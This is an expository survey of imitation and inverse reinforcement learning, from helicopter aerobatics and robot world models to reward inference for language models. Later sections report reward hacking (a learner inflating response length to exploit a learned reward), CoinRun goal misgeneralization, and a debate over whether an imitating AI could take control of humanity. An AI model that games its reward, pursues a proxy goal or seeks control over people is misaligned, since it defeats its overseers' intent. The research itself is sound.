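Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used the procedure on a radio-controlled helicopter in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. The helicopter learned forward flips, sideways rolls and two kinds of funnel, in which it flies sideways in a circle at a steep pitch. For the flips and rolls, five minutes of data from a pilot working each control in turn produced a model that was good enough at the first attempt. The funnels took two more rounds. The helicopter repeated its flips without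 pausing to hover, so the controller had to correct the errors of one flip during the next.

The reward had 24 features, mostly squared errors and squared control movements. The researchers tried to infer the weights from the pilot's flights with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, but it often produced weights that led to unsafe flight. They then followed the same general idea by hand, raising or lowering the weights for the features where the helicopter differed most from the pilot. The algorithm's guarantee covers the policies it has found by the time it stops, but a real helicopter has to survive every policy tested along the way.

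The same group later avoided most of this tuning. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), the pilot flew a manoeuvre about ten times, and an algorithm combined roughly the best five flights into an estimate of the path the pilot intended. The reward penalised departures from that path. A fairly wide range of penalties worked, probably because the helicopter could physically fly the inferred path. The researchers built a rough model of the dynamics from twenty minutes of earlier flight data. Its predictions of vertical acceleration could be wrong by as much as 3g in aggressive manoeuvres, so they also used the demonstrations to correct the model near the path. After an unsatisfactory flight, they added the new data and refitted the model.

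The researchers could teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, and the controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better. When a gust pushes the helicopter off the path, the controller calculates a way back, even if the pilot never demonstrated one. The calculation is most reliable near the path, where the corrected model applies.

### Starting practice where the expert has been

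A helicopter controller can plan efficiently because engineers know the general form of the dynamics and have fast methods for problems of that form. Most learners have to find good behaviour by trial and error, and an adversarial method repeats the search whenever the reward changes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, find it odd to replace the fairly easy problem of imitating someone with a hard problem that the learner must solve repeatedly. They prove that in the worst case the number of interactions grows as |A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions and H the horizon. With two actions and a horizon of 50 steps, |A|^H is about a million billion.

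The demonstrations already show where a good policy spends its time, much as a few waypoints would help someone trying to find the way through a maze. The learner can use this information by starting its practice from the expert's states. One of the two algorithms that Swamy and colleagues propose works backwards:

1. Place the learner in states the expert reached at the last step, and choose the rule for that step that does best there.
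2. Place it in the expert's states one step earlier, let it try an action, and have it follow the rule already chosen for the rest of the run. Use the results to choose the rule for this step.
3. Repeat until the first step has a rule.

At each stage, "best" means best under the reward that puts the learner furthest behind the expert. The learner does not have to search through whole runs, and the practice needed for each stage grows with the cube of the horizon rather than exponentially.

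The drawback of this saving is that the learner has practised only from the expert's states, so one early mistake can still take it somewhere unfamiliar, and the worst-case loss is again of order εH², as with cloning. In many tasks, however, practice teaches the learner something that cloning can't. Swamy and colleagues describe a road with three parallel rows where the goal is to stay out of the bottom one. The expert always drives along the middle. Suppose the learner's rule for the second step wrongly goes down 10 per cent of the time, and all its later rules go straight. A clone copies "straight" at the first step, and over 100 steps it loses about ten steps' worth of reward on average. A learner that tries different first steps and then follows its own later rules finds that it should go up first, because a wrong move down then leaves it in the middle row. An expert asked about the first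 step would presumably say "straight", since the expert doesn't make the later mistake.

Swamy and colleagues also combine the two kinds of practice in a method called FILTER. Some practice runs start from the expert's states, which makes good behaviour easier to find, and the rest start from the beginning, which exposes the learner to the results of its own mistakes. The loss is at most the smaller of a quadratic and a linear bound in the horizon. But each bound depends on the learner's error on one kind of run, and they found it difficult to prove that training on a mixture makes either error small.

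In the simulated walking tasks, a clone trained on 25 demonstrations already matched the expert, so the researchers made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one, which never happened in the demonstrations. FILTER found strong policies with much less practice than an improved version of GAIL on four of five tasks, including two mazes for a four-legged robot. Starting every run from an expert state worked best in the mazes, while starting only half the runs that way worked better in the walking tasks.

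Researchers usually can't place a physical robot in an arbitrary state, so these savings are mostly limited to simulators. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* develops a broader form of the idea. For each new reward, the learner only has to do as well as the expert, rather than find the best possible policy, and it can use the demonstrations while it searches.

### When the learner can't follow the expert

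Starting from the expert's states makes sense if the learner could in principle behave like the expert. A robot with different joints or poorer sensors may not be able to. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point itself. A robot arm might bring a peg to a hole but fail to insert it because it lacks the sense of touch that guided the human expert.

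*Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes an apparent conflict between preventing compounding errors and avoiding an exhaustive search. The later, fuller version, *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, shows that without further assumptions, a learner that can't represent the expert's policy needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the horizon on some tasks. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert for the exact value of any action.

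The positive result depends on how limited the learner is. Consider the expert's states, and compare the improvement that an ideal change of actions would bring there with the improvement that the learner's own class of policies can achieve. Let ε_Π be the largest gap between the two, over all the policies and rewards under consideration. After n rounds of updating the reward and practising, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

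Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|𝓡| / n)

where ε is the error left by each round of practice and |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. More practice can shrink the second term, and more rounds shrink the third. The first term is permanent. If ε_Π doesn't grow with the horizon, the whole loss can grow linearly, although the learner never becomes able to copy the expert.

That bound still assumes that the learner practises from the expert's states, some of which may be useless to it. The paper argues that practice should also start from states that the best policy the learner can achieve would visit. Nobody knows this policy in advance, but an engineer may have other recordings that cover its states, such as mediocre runs by a robot of the same build. These recordings help more when they cover those states well. For example, they are more useful if the policy spends at most five times as long in any state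 as the recorded robot did than if it spends up to 500 times as long. A large collection of clumsy runs by such a robot can therefore provide better starting points than a few perfect runs by a person.

In one test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. In a milder version, a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the maze. The robot learned faster in both versions when practice started from achievable states rather than the expert's states, and with the barrier, only practice from achievable states solved the task. In another experiment, the researchers changed the lengths of the robot's limbs, so it couldn't be placed in the expert's states without deforming its body. Starting from achievable states again sped up learning. These tests give the method an advantage, because the additional recordings came from the best achievable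 policy, which an engineer wouldn't normally have.

### Searching for a correction at run time

The methods described so far use practice to improve a policy, which then acts without looking ahead. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025), the robot also plans while it works. Jain and colleagues reason that to recover from a mistake, a robot must predict what an action will lead to and judge which outcomes are better. SAILOR learns a *world model* to predict outcomes and a reward to judge them, using the demonstrations and the robot's own practice.

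The world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change after each action. The reward is a network trained to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the learner's. A third component, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the end of a plan. It subtracts a penalty when several copies of the critic disagree. At each moment the robot does the following:

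1. A diffusion policy, cloned from the demonstrations, proposes the next eight actions.
2. The planner generates 256 random corrections to this proposal.
3. The world model predicts where each corrected plan would lead, and the reward and the critic score the predicted states.
4. The planner generates new corrections around the ones that scored best. After six rounds of this, it settles on a plan.
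5. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and starts over.

If a gripper has closed beside a cup, the cloned policy may still propose lifting. The search can find a correction that opens the gripper and moves it sideways, provided the world model predicts the effect and the result earns a higher reward.

For about the first fifth of the practice budget, the cloned policy acts alone so that the other components can learn about its mistakes. The full system then practises, and the world model trains on equal amounts of expert and learner data. Periodically, the program runs the search from recent states and trains the cloned policy to propose the corrected actions directly. This *distillation* resembles DAgger, except that the search supplies the corrections instead of a human expert.

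Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks from three benchmarks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and hanging a tool. They provided from one demonstration for the door to 100 for the hardest tasks, and allowed 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice. SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations on every task and at every dataset size. On three tasks, they also trained the cloned policy on five to ten times as many demonstrations, up to 200. Its success rate levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and remained below SAILOR's.

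The clone had no practice, whereas SAILOR's largest practice budget allowed at least 2,500 attempts at a 200-step task. The result shows that practice can replace demonstrations, which is worthwhile when practice is easier to obtain. Comparing SAILOR with a learner that also practised isolates the benefit of the world model. That learner trained its reward in the same way but adjusted the diffusion policy directly, and it failed to match SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

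Removing any one of the initial phase, the mixed training data or the distillation made the results worse. Distillation matters particularly for recovery because it gives the cloned policy examples of getting out of errors that its earlier versions made.

In the most direct test of recovery, the researchers let the cloned policy fail, rewound the simulation to a point where failure was not yet certain, and handed control to SAILOR. In the examples they show, SAILOR completed the task. The learned reward also fell at the moment the cloned policy went wrong, for instance when it grasped a tool properly but then narrowly missed the hook.

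A planner that searches hard enough may find plans that score well on a learned reward but fail at the real task, a problem called *reward hacking*. Jain and colleagues tested for this by increasing the number of sampled corrections. Success rose up to 256 corrections, the number used in training, and did not fall with eight times as many. This is encouraging, but the search only adjusts eight-step plans that a competent policy has already proposed. A planner with more freedom would have more opportunities to exploit errors in the reward.

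### Practice on real robots

SAILOR practised in simulation. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) had two robot arms practise on physical tasks, starting with untrained networks. Like SAILOR, its method, MPAIL2, combines a world model, a learned reward and planning at run time. MPAIL2 receives only the observations from each demonstration, such as camera images, and not the expert's actions. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. The clone was a diffusion policy that did receive the expert's actions.

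| Task | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, final version | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

Practice on pick-and-place took less than 40 minutes, including the time to reset the scene and update the networks, which is short enough to be realistic outside a simulator. Planning mattered a great deal. Without it, the best version succeeded in only 16 per cent of pick-and-place trials.

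The first two columns differ because the researchers saved the networks after every ten attempts and afterwards picked the version that succeeded most often. Someone who couldn't measure success would have to use the final version, which did worse than the clone at pushing a block. Han and colleagues blame much of the instability of such methods on the reward, which keeps changing throughout training and so can spoil a policy that already works.

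### Why a cautious learner never maps the way back

A world model is also approximate, so a policy trained on runs it simulates may learn to visit states where the model's errors favour the policy. A common defence, used by the imitation method CMIL (Kolev and others, 2024), is to train several copies of the model and penalise the policy wherever their predictions disagree.

The penalty makes the learner safer to train, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that the policy then avoids states where the model is uncertain. Because the same policy collects the real data, the model stays uncertain about those states. Many of them lie just off the expert's path, where a gust, a sensor error or a slip will eventually put the robot.

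Low average error during practice doesn't rule this out. If a disturbed robot spends up to 100 times as much of its time in certain states as an undisturbed one, its average model error can be up to 100 times as large. If ordinary practice never reaches those states, the average error during practice puts no useful limit on the error there.

An obvious remedy is to seek out uncertain states, but most of what is unfamiliar to a robot has nothing to do with its task. Chen and colleagues' method, RECON, looks for states that are uncertain and from which the robot could probably get back. It trains two policies. The main policy does the task and stays cautious. The other, the *explorer*, exists only to collect data. RECON scores how recoverable a state is as follows:

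1. The explorer imagines a run in the world model and ends in some state.
2. From there, the main policy takes over for five imagined steps.
3. A discriminator scores how expert-like each of the last three steps is.
4. The program compares each score D with δ, the main policy's usual score, and calculates

G = the largest value of 1 / (1 + exp(−(D − δ)/0.05))

If the main policy's best score is 0.05 above its usual level, G is 0.73. If its best score is 0.1 below, G is 0.12. U is the disagreement between the copies of the model. At each step, the main policy's reward is D − 10U and the explorer's is D + 10UG, so uncertainty lowers the main policy's reward but raises the explorer's, with a larger increase where G is higher. In a 500-step practice run, the explorer takes control for 15 bursts of ten steps each, and the main policy controls the rest. Both add to the same data, but only the main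 policy is used after training.

Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL in eight simulated environments, giving both methods equal amounts of demonstration and practice. The main policies have the same objective, so the comparison mostly isolates the choice of data. The table lists CMIL's results first and RECON's second, with scores for the two walking and balancing tasks and success rates for the rest.

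| Environment | Undisturbed | With a delay | With impulses or altered dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 906 / 909 | 409 / 596 | 864 / 916 |
| Walker Run | 421 / 594 | 133 / 185 | 379 / 515 |
| Drawer Open | 100% / 100% | 95% / 97% | 100% / 93% |
| Faucet Close | 30% / 70% | 5% / 85% | 16% / 66% |
| Handle Press | 75% / 70% | 80% / 80% | 78% / 86% |
| Hammer | 0% / 3% | 8% / 26% | 10% / 4% |
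| U-Maze | 40% / 45% | 37% / 44% | 33% / 38% |
| PointMaze | 41% / 100% | 30% / 100% | 16% / 47% |

They also tested both methods with random noise in the actions. Across all three kinds of disturbance, none of which occurred in training, RECON did better in 19 of 24 comparisons and worse in four. The averages come from only three training runs and are uneven (RECON closed the faucet more often with a delay than without one, for example), so small differences mean little. Both methods largely failed at hammering.

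The extra data are meant to help the learner correct errors like one in PointMaze, where momentum carries it towards the wall at a turn. CMIL had collected little data about correcting this error and often ended up against the wall. RECON's explorer spent more time close to the expert's route and less in remote parts of the maze. When the researchers removed G and rewarded uncertainty alone, learning started well but later performance fell, most clearly in PointMaze and Walker Run. The main policy was also much more likely to return from states with high predicted recoverability.

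However, RECON checks only five steps, so a return that takes 20 will tend to score like no return at all. The score will also be low for states from which the expert could recover but the main policy can't yet, so the explorer has little incentive to visit them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates need to become more reliable further from the data.

### Irreversible mistakes and unsafe practice

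Practice can teach a robot to avoid the ditch but not to drive out of it. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* acknowledges that its condition misses this difference. On a task like walking along a cliff, no policy can recover from a single wrong step, and ε_Π doesn't measure whether recovery is possible. The paper also leaves open whether a learner should be held to the expert's ability to recover when their abilities differ. For example, a rally driver can save a skid that would put a slower-reacting robot off the road.

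A learner usually has to make a mistake, or one close to it, to find out that it is irreversible. That does no harm in a simulator. When Han and colleagues' robots failed to push a block properly, someone had to reset the scene. That many failures would be unacceptable with a helicopter, so Abbeel and his co-authors tested only controllers meant to fly well and rejected reward weights that looked dangerous. World models reduce the number of real attempts, but they predict crashes only as well as their data from nearby states allow. RECON's score should steer the explorer away from states with no way back, but early in training the model has little basis for recognising them. A human supervisor can take over before a mistake becomes irreversible, but this again requires an expert.

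### A reward for looking like the expert

SAILOR, MPAIL2 and RECON all score outcomes by how closely they resemble the demonstrations. As with GAIL, the states on the way back from a mistake score badly if nobody demonstrated a recovery, so the plan and the critic together must cover enough future steps to include the return to familiar states. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so the learned reward can't reliably indicate which of several ways back the expert would prefer.

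The learned reward can also be wrong in states the expert never reached. Suppose a robot has learned to wash a cup and put it on a shelf, and during practice it cracks a cup against the tap. A person would throw the cup away. But every demonstration ends with a cup on the shelf, so the learned reward is likely to favour shelving the cracked cup, and further practice will make the robot better at shelving it.

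## Whether inferring a reward adds anything for language models

Practice takes far fewer resources for a language model than for a robot, and a program can restart the model from any point in any text. These conditions favour methods that infer a reward and practise against it, but developers who want a model to behave like a set of good examples usually start by training it to copy them.

### Supervised fine-tuning as cloning

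Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they continue this training on a smaller collection of prompts with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) explains why this is behavioural cloning. As in distillation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Suppose the prompt asks what colour the sky is, and the expert's response begins "The color of". One training example pairs the prompt with "The", and the next pairs the prompt plus "The" with "color". Fine-tuning maximises the total log probability of the expert's tokens, just as cloning does for a driver's actions.

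The dynamics are simple because each chosen token is added to the end of the text, so the learner knows exactly where every action leads without demonstrations or practice. On a motorway, that knowledge lets a planner steer a car from the grass back onto the road. It helps much less with text, because knowing that "blue" will come after "is" doesn't show whether "blue" is correct. The certainty also ends when the model's response does, because a user's reply or a search result adds text that the model didn't choose.

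### When both methods produce the same model

A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, closely related to the maximum entropy method, looks for the reward r that minimises

L(r) = J*(r) − (the expert's average total reward under r)

J*(r) is the highest score any policy can get, where the score is the average total reward plus β times the entropy of the policy's choices. A small L means the expert's score is close to J*(r).

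Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a result that starts from rewards instead of policies. For any set of candidate rewards, they consider the policy that scores highest under each one. With unlimited demonstrations, choosing a reward by minimising L is equivalent to choosing among those policies by maximum likelihood, as cloning does. If the dynamics are deterministic, this also holds for any finite set of demonstrations.

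The proof is short for deterministic dynamics. Let V(s) be the best score obtainable from state s onwards. If action a leads to state s′, the best policy satisfies

β log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Now add this up over all the steps of a demonstration. The value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and nothing remains to be earned at the end. This leaves

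−β Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(s₁) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The left side is β times the log loss that cloning minimises. The right side is how far the demonstration falls short of the best score from the same prompt, and L is the average of this shortfall over the demonstrations. The same reward therefore minimises both the log loss and L, provided the learner practises on the prompts used in the demonstrations.

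For example, suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The best policy gives them probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent, and V for the prompt is 2.41. If the expert gave the first response, the shortfall is 2.41 − 2, or 0.41, and the log loss is −log 0.665, also 0.41.

When chance affects the next state, each step adds a term for luck, which is the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. These terms average out over unlimited demonstrations but not over a finite number. Maximum likelihood can then get stuck in local optima, but minimising L can't, because it remains a convex problem.

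Even where the two methods are exactly equivalent, one may be easier to set up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend inferring a reward if a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning in the opposite case. For language, though, the usual reward model is a copy of the policy's network with a different final layer, so it isn't obviously simpler than the policy. A reward does have uses that a policy lacks, such as training a learner in a new environment.

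In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extended the equivalence by proving that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, another method that infers a reward. A fine-tuned model therefore already contains an implicit reward for every token. They extracted this reward by comparing the model with a baseline, then trained the model on it with reinforcement learning. The resulting models consistently beat the original fine-tuned models on instruction-following tests. The equivalence gives no reason to expect this, since the reward came from the same demonstrations and model.

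### Judging may be simpler than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates the same puzzle, mainly with preference data, which consist of pairs of responses and a record of which one a judge preferred. Developers can train a model directly on the pairs, for example by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), or they can first train a reward model to predict the preferences and then use reinforcement learning. Training a reward model first can lose information about the preferences but can't add any, and neither can the learner's own samples. The paper proves that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum.

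They proved a similar result for demonstrations. A method called SPIN treats the expert's response as preferred and the learner's own as rejected. In a simplified version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The learner's own samples add only a term equivalent to reinforcement learning with the same reward for every response, so the term can't favour any response over another.

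In practice, training a reward model first worked better than training the policy directly on the preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text, using DPO for both methods to keep the comparison fair. The reward model started from the same network as the policy and learned from the same pairs. The current policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. When the researchers varied the amount of preference data, this method's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

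They tested several explanations for the benefit. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from having more samples. The reward model still improved the policy when they trained everything on one model's summaries, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on reward models being able to learn from more varied data. Reward models ranked unfamiliar summaries better than the rewards implied by the policies did, but they also predicted preferences better on familiar summaries, so generalizing better to unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

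Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, checking that a path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing the right turn in every cell. The apprentice on Abbeel and Ng's grid needed few demonstrations for a similar reason. Large networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so a reward model can learn a simple reward function. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple reward function. Training directly on the pairs doesn't narrow the search, because the score a policy implies for each token depends on everything that could follow that token, so the score is as complicated as the policy itself.

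If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this on two such tasks. When they limited summaries to two words, the reward model improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. When they scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text, which a judge would have to memorise, the reward model brought no improvement. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging ordinary summaries is fairly simple.

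Correctly predicting results is stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting it to them afterwards, though two-word summaries may just leave less room for improvement. The explanation is compatible with the equivalence theorems because they describe exact optima, not what a network learns from limited data. It doesn't easily account for Li and colleagues' result, because they took their token rewards from a policy, and such rewards should be as complicated as the policy.

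### Rewards learned from demonstrations

An earlier trial used demonstrations without preferences. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote inverse Q-learning as supervised fine-tuning with an extra penalty. For each expert token, the loss is

−log π(a | s) + λ[log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

The expression in square brackets is the reward implied by the policy and its value estimates, so the penalty discourages explanations that need large rewards. The V(s′) term also links each token to what comes later. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. The method can train on recorded demonstrations alone.

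In models of up to 3 billion parameters, accuracy on school mathematics and the quality of summaries improved slightly, while the variety of responses increased more. The reward learned by a version that also practised had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, compared with −0.05 for ordinary fine-tuning. In mathematics, its correlation with correct answers was only 0.17. Practice made responses more varied but hardly improved performance.

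More recent trials rely on practice and report larger gains. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, in which a critic compares the expert's and the learner's answers to the same question and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The learner earns a reward when the critic picks its answer, and a smaller one for a tie. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to written reasoning, in a method called R-AIRL. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) develops PARED, whose discriminator receives only eight measured features of a response, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness.

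| Method and task | Measure | Fine-tuning alone | Inferred reward | Reward from an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, making 24 from four numbers | Accuracy | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| RARO, general mathematics | Accuracy | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| RARO, poetry | Wins against the expert's poem | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker exists |
| R-AIRL, school mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) | Accuracy | 70.1% | 85.8% | – |
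| R-AIRL, mixed subjects (Llama3.1-8B) | Accuracy | 47.2% | 43.3% | – |
| PARED, helpful and harmless replies | Wins against the original model | 79.0% | 72.1%, or 85.8% after fine-tuning | – |

RARO's results depend partly on letting the learner reason before it answers. The demonstrations contain answers without working, and the fine-tuned model learned to answer directly, while RARO's learner could first write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On the number puzzle, RARO scored 33.1 per cent with 256 tokens, less than fine-tuning, and 61.3 per cent with 4,096. But reasoning alone wasn't enough. When Cai and colleagues had the original model explain each expert answer and then fine-tuned on the explanations, puzzle accuracy was only 12.5 per cent.

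The equivalence with maximum likelihood helps explain why RARO is useful. A developer who wanted to clone only the answers while letting the model reason would have to add up the probability of each answer over every piece of reasoning that could lead to it, which is far too much to compute. Cai and colleagues derived RARO as a practical way to increase that same likelihood. An inferred reward can therefore help even if cloning has the same optimum in theory.

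RARO also improved general mathematics, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. This result is compatible with the idea that the benefit comes from easy judging, because the critic is given the expert's answer alongside the learner's, and comparing two answers is usually easier than checking one from scratch.

R-AIRL did better than fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but this count favours R-AIRL somewhat because Fanconi and colleagues took the best of three versions in each combination. Their critic also learns to treat a response as good if its final answer matches the expert's. For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, this is close to having an answer key. The learned rewards were reusable, though. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards trained on various models and tasks to choose one of 16 responses from a separately fine-tuned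 model. This beat a random choice in all 18 combinations they tried, by up to 13 percentage points.

PARED worked best when applied after fine-tuning. With 4,000 demonstrations, it raised the fine-tuned model's win rate from 79.0 to 85.8 per cent, but it did worse than fine-tuning when it started from the original model. With only 500 demonstrations, it beat fine-tuning whether it started from the original model or the fine-tuned one. Because PARED also used information from a model that rated responses, Wiliński and colleagues tried rewarding those ratings directly. After fine-tuning, this lowered the win rate to 73.8 per cent, so the demonstrations contributed something that the ratings lacked. With a different model, Gemma 3-4B, rewarding the ratings directly gave a win rate of 75.9 per cent, against 61.8 for PARED. In both comparisons, a single language model judged the responses.

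The same study shows how a learner can exploit an inferred reward. When the researchers stopped updating the discriminator, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, because longer responses earned a higher reward. The discriminator came to rate the learner's responses as more expert-like than the expert's own, and the win rate was only 58.1 per cent. Continued updates kept the average near 648 tokens.

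An inferred reward can also supplement an answer checker. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani and colleagues trained models to fix software bugs. Models rewarded only for correctness had the highest accuracy but rewrote large amounts of code, while models fine-tuned on human fixes made small, local edits but were less accurate. The combined method rewards a fix for resembling a human one only if it is correct, and it achieved strong accuracy with edits close to human ones.

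On-policy distillation also trains a model on its own text, but without inferring a reward. The main comparisons for RARO, R-AIRL and PARED don't include this method, so they only partly separate the benefit of the inferred reward from the benefit of training on the model's own text.

### The model's own errors as unobserved states

For a language model, an important kind of state the expert never reached is a text containing the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model writes 7 × 8 = 54 during a calculation. It can't delete the line, so it can't return to the expert's error-free path. If only the final answer counts, the model can still recover by writing that 54 was wrong and continuing from 56, but if the whole text has to resemble the expert's, it can't fully make up for the error.

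Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that the usual argument for practice, that it teaches a learner to recover, applies to language models that cannot backtrack. Wulfmeier and colleagues give the same reason for the small effect of practice in their trial. One solution is to change the dynamics, as Cundy and Ermon did in *SequenceMatch* (2023) by giving the model a backspace action to remove a token that makes the text unlike anything in the training data. Their method did better than maximum likelihood at generating text and at arithmetic.

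A language model can also backtrack in the text it writes. On the number puzzle, RARO's learner tried a combination, got a total that was too high and tried another. The fine-tuned model didn't backtrack. Demonstrations that contain only correct answers have no examples of backtracking, just as ALVINN's driver gave no examples of steering back to the centre.

A language model may be able to correct a mistake but fail to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui compared how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle the same errors in someone else's text. On average, the models missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors that they could correct in someone else's text. Adding a word that signals a correction reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent without further training. Tsui connects the problem to training text that contains few corrections. As *Cross-Context Review*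 (2026) notes, the average comes from 14 open models not trained to reason at length, so it may not apply to current reasoning models.

Uncorrected errors can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models carry out long series of simple steps and found that earlier errors in the text made later ones more likely. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Removing all but the most recent steps from the text helped considerably, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on the removed steps. According to the summary of this work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same weakness, but letting a model reason before each answer eliminated it.

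Whether an inferred reward encourages corrections depends on what it scores. RARO's critic compares only the answers, so a false start in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward if the answer is good. A reward that compares every token with polished demonstrations could penalise a correction, because the expert never needed one. Fanconi and colleagues reduce this risk by treating the learner's reasoning as good whenever it reaches the expert's answer, even after a false start. Still, in one incorrect solution they analysed, the token-by-token reward dropped at the first error and continued to penalise later tokens. Scoring only the end of the response gave the most accurate model in seven of their nine combinations. They attribute this to noise in the critic's scores for individual tokens.

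## Whether copying a person or pursuing an inferred goal is safer in unfamiliar situations

A robot that has inferred a reward from demonstrations of washing cups may carefully shelve a cracked one. A robot trained to copy the person's actions, if it has never seen a cracked cup, might do the same, drop it, or stop moving. Neither robot has evidence about what the person would want done with a cracked cup, so which is safer depends on which kind of failure does more harm.

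### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The training reward had been correct, with 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, but going right had always led to the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

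Langosco and colleagues argue that this failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes accidents while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Which failure is worse depends on the task. On a motorway, arbitrary steering can kill someone within seconds, while a planner with the wrong weights on lanes but the right weight on collisions will still avoid other cars. The planner becomes the greater danger when it can carry out long plans that nobody can interrupt.

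The CoinRun agent learned by trial and error, and its final policy mapped images to actions, so the experiment didn't compare a planner with a copier. A clone trained on recordings of a person who always found the coin at the end of the level could also learn to run right. It might then run past a misplaced coin just as skilfully, so copying doesn't guarantee the clumsier kind of failure.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that doesn't require the designer to know in advance which levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. The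 method assumes that the agent can train in those levels and that the reward is reliable there. Neither assumption holds for a situation that nobody can reproduce before the system is in use.

### The argument that a strong imitator is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider the most extreme failure, in which an AI system gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. They argue that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate people would very probably not do this, because no human has ever gained such control and very few would cause or allow extinction if they did. An AI system that did both would be imitating people extremely poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

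The conclusion is narrow, since an imitator could still lie, steal or crash a car as people do. It depends mostly on the assumption that the imitator stays accurate, and an imitator can be accurate in recorded states but not in the states it reaches itself. However, aimless errors would hardly ever lead to a successful takeover, so most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer are about how part of the imitator could develop its own goal.

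Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an imitator that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must be able to reason from goals to actions, and that this reasoning might lead to the conclusion that controlling people is the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation requires only the ordinary, somewhat lazy reasoning that people do. They add that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. Part of the network might compute which emails would get a computer factory built, but the factory won't be built unless something sends them.

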